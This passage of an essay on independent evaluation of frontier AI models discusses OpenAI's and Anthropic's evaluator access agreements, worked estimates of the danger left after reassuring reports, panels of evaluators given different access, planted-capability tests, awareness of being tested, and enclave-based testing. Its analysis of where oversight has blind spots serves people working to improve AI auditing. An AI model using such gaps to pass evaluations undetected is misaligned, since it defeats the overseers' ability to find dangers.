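Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but many researchers think the November agreements fall short of that. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement could discourage employees from raising a problem their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

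Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld something for security or because it was unfavourable, since information about a model's weaknesses is often security-sensitive.

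OpenAI's own announcement acknowledges part of the gap. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a footnote describes METR's assessment as less expansive than METR had proposed. METR's October proposal said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.)

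OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurances, wrote that it was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, but he still welcomes the programme because nobody forced the company to create it.

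OpenAI is right that an assessor can answer a well-defined question without all the access an employee has. Narrow access is a bigger problem when nobody knows what to ask. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for instance, changed significantly after return visits. An assessor whose agreement covers only one training run may be unable to follow a clue that leads to a different run.

### Early results from deeper access

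METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the METR team's access, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. By contrast, in its summary of a pilot exercise with four companies earlier in the year, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Deeper access can therefore make a report more informative but harder for other evaluators to check. If a second evaluator reads only the public version and agrees with METR, that agreement adds little, because the evaluator hasn't seen most of the key evidence.

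Transluce faces a stricter version of this problem because its agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only the findings on released models. If Transluce publishes no warning about internal models, that isn't reassuring, because it may not be free to publish one. The pilot was due to begin only in December, so its results will take longer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

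### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A common standard could leave all evaluators working under the same conditions, with the same blind spots. If regulators accept 20 business days as adequate, developers may see little reason to offer 30. If the standard counts a helpful-only version as enough, a developer can cite it to refuse an evaluator's request for fine-tuning.

This worry is still rather remote for testing time, because most known testing periods are well under 20 business days and a binding minimum would help nearly everyone. It is more serious for access to internals, where practice is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that early norms can shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically demand. A standard based on what developers allow today could make today's limits look reasonable for years. The paper's separate goal of AAL-2 for leading developers is one way to prevent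 this, since a company at the baseline would still have a higher level to reach.

The earlier worked example starts from a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose a new minimum level of access raised the share of dangers that evaluators' access can reveal from 60% to 75%. After three reassuring reports, the remaining chance of danger would fall from 9.2% to 6.0%, a real improvement even if no developer offers more than the minimum.

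But a single reassuring report from an evaluator whose access could reveal 95% of dangers would leave a 5.7% chance of danger. If a developer used the new standard to replace that evaluator with three who had only the minimum access, the remaining risk would be slightly higher, but the developer could cite three reports instead of one.

Transluce plans to report what access it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If other evaluators did the same, readers could see whether a developer gave only the minimum access because nobody asked for more or because it refused their requests.

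## Giving evaluators different access on purpose

Even a higher minimum standard can leave every evaluator with the same blind spots. A developer or regulator could instead give some evaluators access that others lack, so that no single limit applies to all of them.

Access already varies somewhat, since METR can see much more at Anthropic than SecureBio can. But those differences come from separate agreements with separate purposes. In a planned panel, the organiser would choose the differences to cover known blind spots.

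### Designing a varied panel

The organiser first lists the limits that apply to every evaluator of a model, including those that evaluators impose on themselves. For each limit, the organiser then finds at least one evaluator who can work without it.

| Limit that every evaluator shares | What at least one evaluator gets instead |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on its own examples |
| No view of the model's internals | Activations, which it studies with probes it has built itself |
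| A checkpoint chosen by the developer | A free choice among the saved checkpoints |
| A few days of testing | Several weeks, starting before the final checkpoint is ready |
| The usual token budget | Ten times as many tokens |
| Unchecked statements about training | The training records |

Lifting all of these limits for the same evaluator would be a mistake. Nobody else could catch that evaluator's errors, and if it got a higher score than the others, nobody could tell whether fine-tuning, extra tokens or a different checkpoint caused the difference.

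The organiser also keeps two evaluators on identical terms. In the earlier formula, an evaluator's score falls short of the model's true capability by a shared gap, g, and by the evaluator's own shortfall, e. If evaluator D has deeper access and therefore a smaller gap, its score differs from evaluator i's by

M_D − Mᵢ = (g − g_D) + (eᵢ − e_D)

The first bracket is what the deeper access revealed, and the second is the difference in the evaluators' skill. A single comparison can't separate them, but the two evaluators with the same access give a rough idea of how much skill matters. Suppose they score a model at 60 and 63, and an evaluator who can fine-tune it gets 76. The 13-point gap between 63 and 76 is much larger than the 3-point gap between the first two scores, so the deeper access probably explains most of it. Some of the gain may still come from an ability that the fine-tuning taught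 the model.

Next, the organiser varies the checkpoints and the methods. One evaluator might test a checkpoint from before the model's safety training while another tests the launch candidate, and each might use its own tasks and software. All evaluators should also run the same short set of tasks on the same checkpoint, because otherwise their scores could differ only because they tested different versions. Tlaie and Farrell describe a way to confirm remotely that a model is the right one by checking its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, recommend that developers keep older versions available after a new release so that researchers can repeat tests and make accurate comparisons.

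Finally, the organiser tests each level of access on models with planted capabilities, without telling the evaluators which models have them. Earlier experiments suggest that evaluators who can only write prompts would miss many of these. If the evaluators at one level find all n planted capabilities, the organiser can be 95% confident that their miss rate for capabilities of that kind is no higher than

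1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 45% for five planted capabilities, 26% for ten and about 10% for thirty. A few planted models can therefore show that a level of access misses something, but dozens are needed to show that it rarely does. Even then, a natural capability may be harder or easier to find than a planted one.

Comparing what the two evaluators on identical terms miss is useful here too. In the earlier worked example, each misses 52% of dangerous models. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same model 27% of the time, but the figure is 42% because their access hides 40% of the dangers from both. If two evaluators keep missing the same planted capabilities, those capabilities are probably either hidden by their access or unusually hard to find. If they miss different ones, adding evaluators with the same access will help.

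### Adding a fourth evaluator with deeper access

In that example, three reassuring reports left a 9.2% chance that a model was dangerous.

Suppose a fourth evaluator has deeper access, which reveals everything the ordinary access does, plus the danger in 75% of the cases hidden from the others. Like them, it finds 80% of the dangers that its access can reveal. Out of 1,000 models, the three ordinary evaluators miss about 81 dangerous ones, including 80 whose danger their access can't reveal. The deeper access reveals the danger in 60 of those 80, and the fourth evaluator finds it in 48. About 32 dangerous models are left among the 832 with four reassuring reports, so the chance that such a model is dangerous falls to 3.9%.

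| Evaluators, all reporting nothing | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|
| Three with ordinary access | 9.2% |
| Unlimited with ordinary access | 9.1% |
| One with deeper access | 6.5% |
| One ordinary and one deeper | 4.4% |
| Three ordinary and one deeper | 3.9% |
| Three with deeper access | 2.6% |

A single evaluator with deeper access is worth more here than any number with ordinary access. One ordinary evaluator and one with deeper access could meet the earlier 5% standard, which no number of ordinary evaluators could. Adding the other two ordinary evaluators lowers the risk only from 4.4% to 3.9%, so the main reason to keep a second one is to learn how much evaluators' skill affects their results.

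### When deeper access depends on the developer

These figures assume that the fourth evaluator's tools work. If the developer supplied the evaluator's probe, fine-tuning service or instructions, a fault in any of these could hide the dangers that the deeper access was supposed to reveal. The next table shows how the benefit shrinks as the developer's tools hide more of the 60 additional cases.

| Share of the 60 cases hidden by the developer's tools | Found by the fourth evaluator | Remaining chance of danger |
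|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 3.9% |
| A quarter | 36 | 5.2% |
| Half | 24 | 6.6% |
| All | 0 | 9.1% |

If the tools hide half of these cases, adding a second deeper evaluator with the same tools lowers the risk only from 6.6% to 6.0%. If the second one builds its own tools and they work properly, the risk falls to 3.3%.

Evaluators shouldn't refuse the developer's help, but at least one should repeat the most important tests with its own tools. Every evaluator should report whose tools produced each result.

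An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, describes OpenAI's firing of three employees for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that characterisation. If he is right, every evaluator who relies on interviews at the company could miss the same information.

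### Parity with the developer's own teams

Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, have proposed a rule for outside evaluators' access in tests for loss of control. If a developer's own evaluation relied on a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should have access that works equally well. The developer can refuse only if it can show that the access is unnecessary, or that an alternative would let outsiders run equally good tests.

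For example, Anthropic has suppressed a model's awareness of being tested to see whether the model then behaves worse. Under Apollo's rule, Anthropic would have to give outsiders a version they could steer in the same way. Apollo also wants a fixed minimum level of access for all evaluators, including raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards.

Parity would remove many of the limits that outsiders share, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it makes the developer's own practice the standard. If the company never looked inside a model, parity alone wouldn't entitle outsiders to do so. If outsiders received the same steering tool as the company's staff, they would also be subject to its faults. Parity therefore works best as a starting point, with some evaluators also using methods the developer hasn't tried.

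### Which access creates which risk

Developers often refuse deeper access on security grounds. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make that objection more specific. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and contributions from 39 experts. They rate how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly.

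The table shows part of their matrix. A dash means that they give no rating.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
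| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because someone can use a model's answers to train a copy of it or look for ways around its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest access overall, but they rate its contribution to theft as only medium, below that of reading the internals. This matters for a varied panel because fine-tuning recovers most planted abilities, and an evaluator can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. The developer can also limit the risk of tampering by giving the evaluator a separate copy of the model and deleting that copy afterwards.

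The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. Few of the cited incidents involve evaluators. The matrix covers the risks of each type of access but not what it reveals, so an organiser can't use it alone to decide which evaluators should get which access. Tests on planted capabilities could show what each type reveals.

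### Deeper access through an API

A developer can offer deeper access without handing over the weights by building what Bucknall and Trager call a research API. The evaluator sends requests, and the developer's servers run them and return only the results. Besides ordinary replies, this API would offer word probabilities, fine-tuning, information about the model, and families of related models that differ in size or training. The developer would give the more sensitive functions only to researchers it had more reason to trust, and only as far as their projects required.

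This is probably the quickest way to put a fine-tuning evaluator on a panel, because commercial APIs already had some of these functions in 2023. Access to internals is harder to provide. Bucknall and Trager left it out of their recommendations because it was sensitive and the research methods were immature. They also warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could work out its approximate weights without much difficulty, so an API for studying internals would need to limit how much data an evaluator can take away.

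### Working on site

An evaluator can also work at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. This makes it harder to steal a model and easier to follow a clue from one set of records to another. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred option but "currently unfeasible", mainly because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body existed to settle the rules. They thought voluntary visits were possible in the meantime, as METR's work at Anthropic has since shown.

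On-site evaluation is now in use but has few settled rules. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares it to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR. On-site evaluators are also the most likely to depend on the company's tools.

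### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to protect both sides with hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the owner of the machine can't look into:

1. One party rents a server whose chips contain secret numbers from the factory. The chips use them to prove that they are genuine.
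2. The server encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches software they have agreed on.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its tests, each over an encrypted connection.
5. Once both have approved the code, the server runs the tests and releases the agreed results. The parties then shut the enclave down.

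In this arrangement, the evaluator tests the model without ever seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. This would help a varied panel because the developer couldn't train its model on the questions, even by accident.

The technique has advanced quickly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software, used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. By 2026, Google and AVERI had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on private questions that no model had processed before. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first test of its kind.

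The trial was still modest. The evaluators only sent prompts, so they learned nothing about the model's internals, and the model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The trial also wasn't fully independent of Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't collude against them, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and some of Google's code was closed to inspection. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement.

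*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes studying a model's internals inside an enclave. Evaluators would measure the model through a standard interface that doesn't reveal its weights, and a separate system would check everything before it left the enclave. The paper considers the underlying hardware ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious: it put secure evaluation in enclaves one to four years away and found it unclear how well current chips would resist an attack.

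An organiser who wanted a varied panel now would therefore have to rely mainly on APIs and on-site work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but it also reports that developers have put less in place than is possible.

### Objections to a varied panel

Developers worry most about theft and leaks, and they have some reason to. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone published the full weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Tlaie and Farrell describe threats to remote evaluation that range from an access key posted online by accident to state espionage.

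But the LLaMA researchers received copies of the model, which none of the three routes above requires. In a varied panel, only one or two evaluators also get the most sensitive access, which creates less risk than giving it to everyone. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that are already common in computer security, such as passwords that expire automatically, records of each session and checks on evaluators' security before they start.

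Staff time is a more serious problem. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now slow enclave tests more than the hardware does, and a varied panel needs a different agreement for almost every member. Deep access also produces more material than a small team can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell sells security services, but his point about volume is fair.

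Standard contracts for each level of access would save some of this time. A varied panel can also be smaller. In the worked example, one evaluator with ordinary access and one with deeper access leave less than half the risk that three with ordinary access do. If staff are scarce, it makes sense to drop the third evaluator with ordinary access before the one with deeper access.

Varied access also makes results harder to compare. The common tasks and checkpoint solve much of this problem, except when a finding depends on access that only one evaluator has. If that evaluator reports a danger, the others can read its transcripts but can't repeat the test. The organiser should therefore reserve the right to give a second evaluator the same access for long enough to check the report. This matters most for work on model internals, because probes have raised false alarms before.

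There may also be too few evaluators to fill the panel. Infobae reports that Anthropic wants evaluators with the expertise to notice when a test has failed who are also financially and operationally independent of the company. Few organisations meet both conditions, and it isn't clear who would pay for more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

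Large consultancies could supply more people, but some already work for the developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Relaxing that condition would fill the panel sooner, but the evaluators might then share a reluctance to criticise the developer instead of a limit on access.

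Not every evaluator needs every skill. An evaluator with biology experts but no specialists in model internals can have ordinary access and plenty of time, while a small team of specialists studies the model's activations.

### When everyone should have the same access

Equal access is better if the developer can give every evaluator deeper access. In the example, three evaluators with deeper access leave a 2.6% chance of danger, compared with 3.9% for three ordinary evaluators and one with deeper access. Varied access makes the most of deep access while it is scarce, but it doesn't justify withholding deep access from an evaluator who could use it safely.

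Identical terms also make sense for comparing models or checking whether a surprising result holds up. They may be good enough when ordinary access already reveals nearly every danger. If it reveals 95% of dangers, three reassuring reports leave a 1.4% chance of danger. An evaluator with deeper access would lower this to 0.5%, which may not justify months of negotiation unless the harm would be extreme. Tests of virology knowledge may come close to this case.

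Equal terms also protect evaluators from favouritism. A developer that decides which evaluator gets which access could give the deepest access to a friendly evaluator and the shallowest to a critic, and describe the result as a varied panel. Bucknall and Trager suggest leaving such decisions to a board that is independent of the company's own research, or to a trusted outside organisation. Where the developer still decides, a common minimum would limit how far it could favour one evaluator over another, and access could still vary above that minimum.
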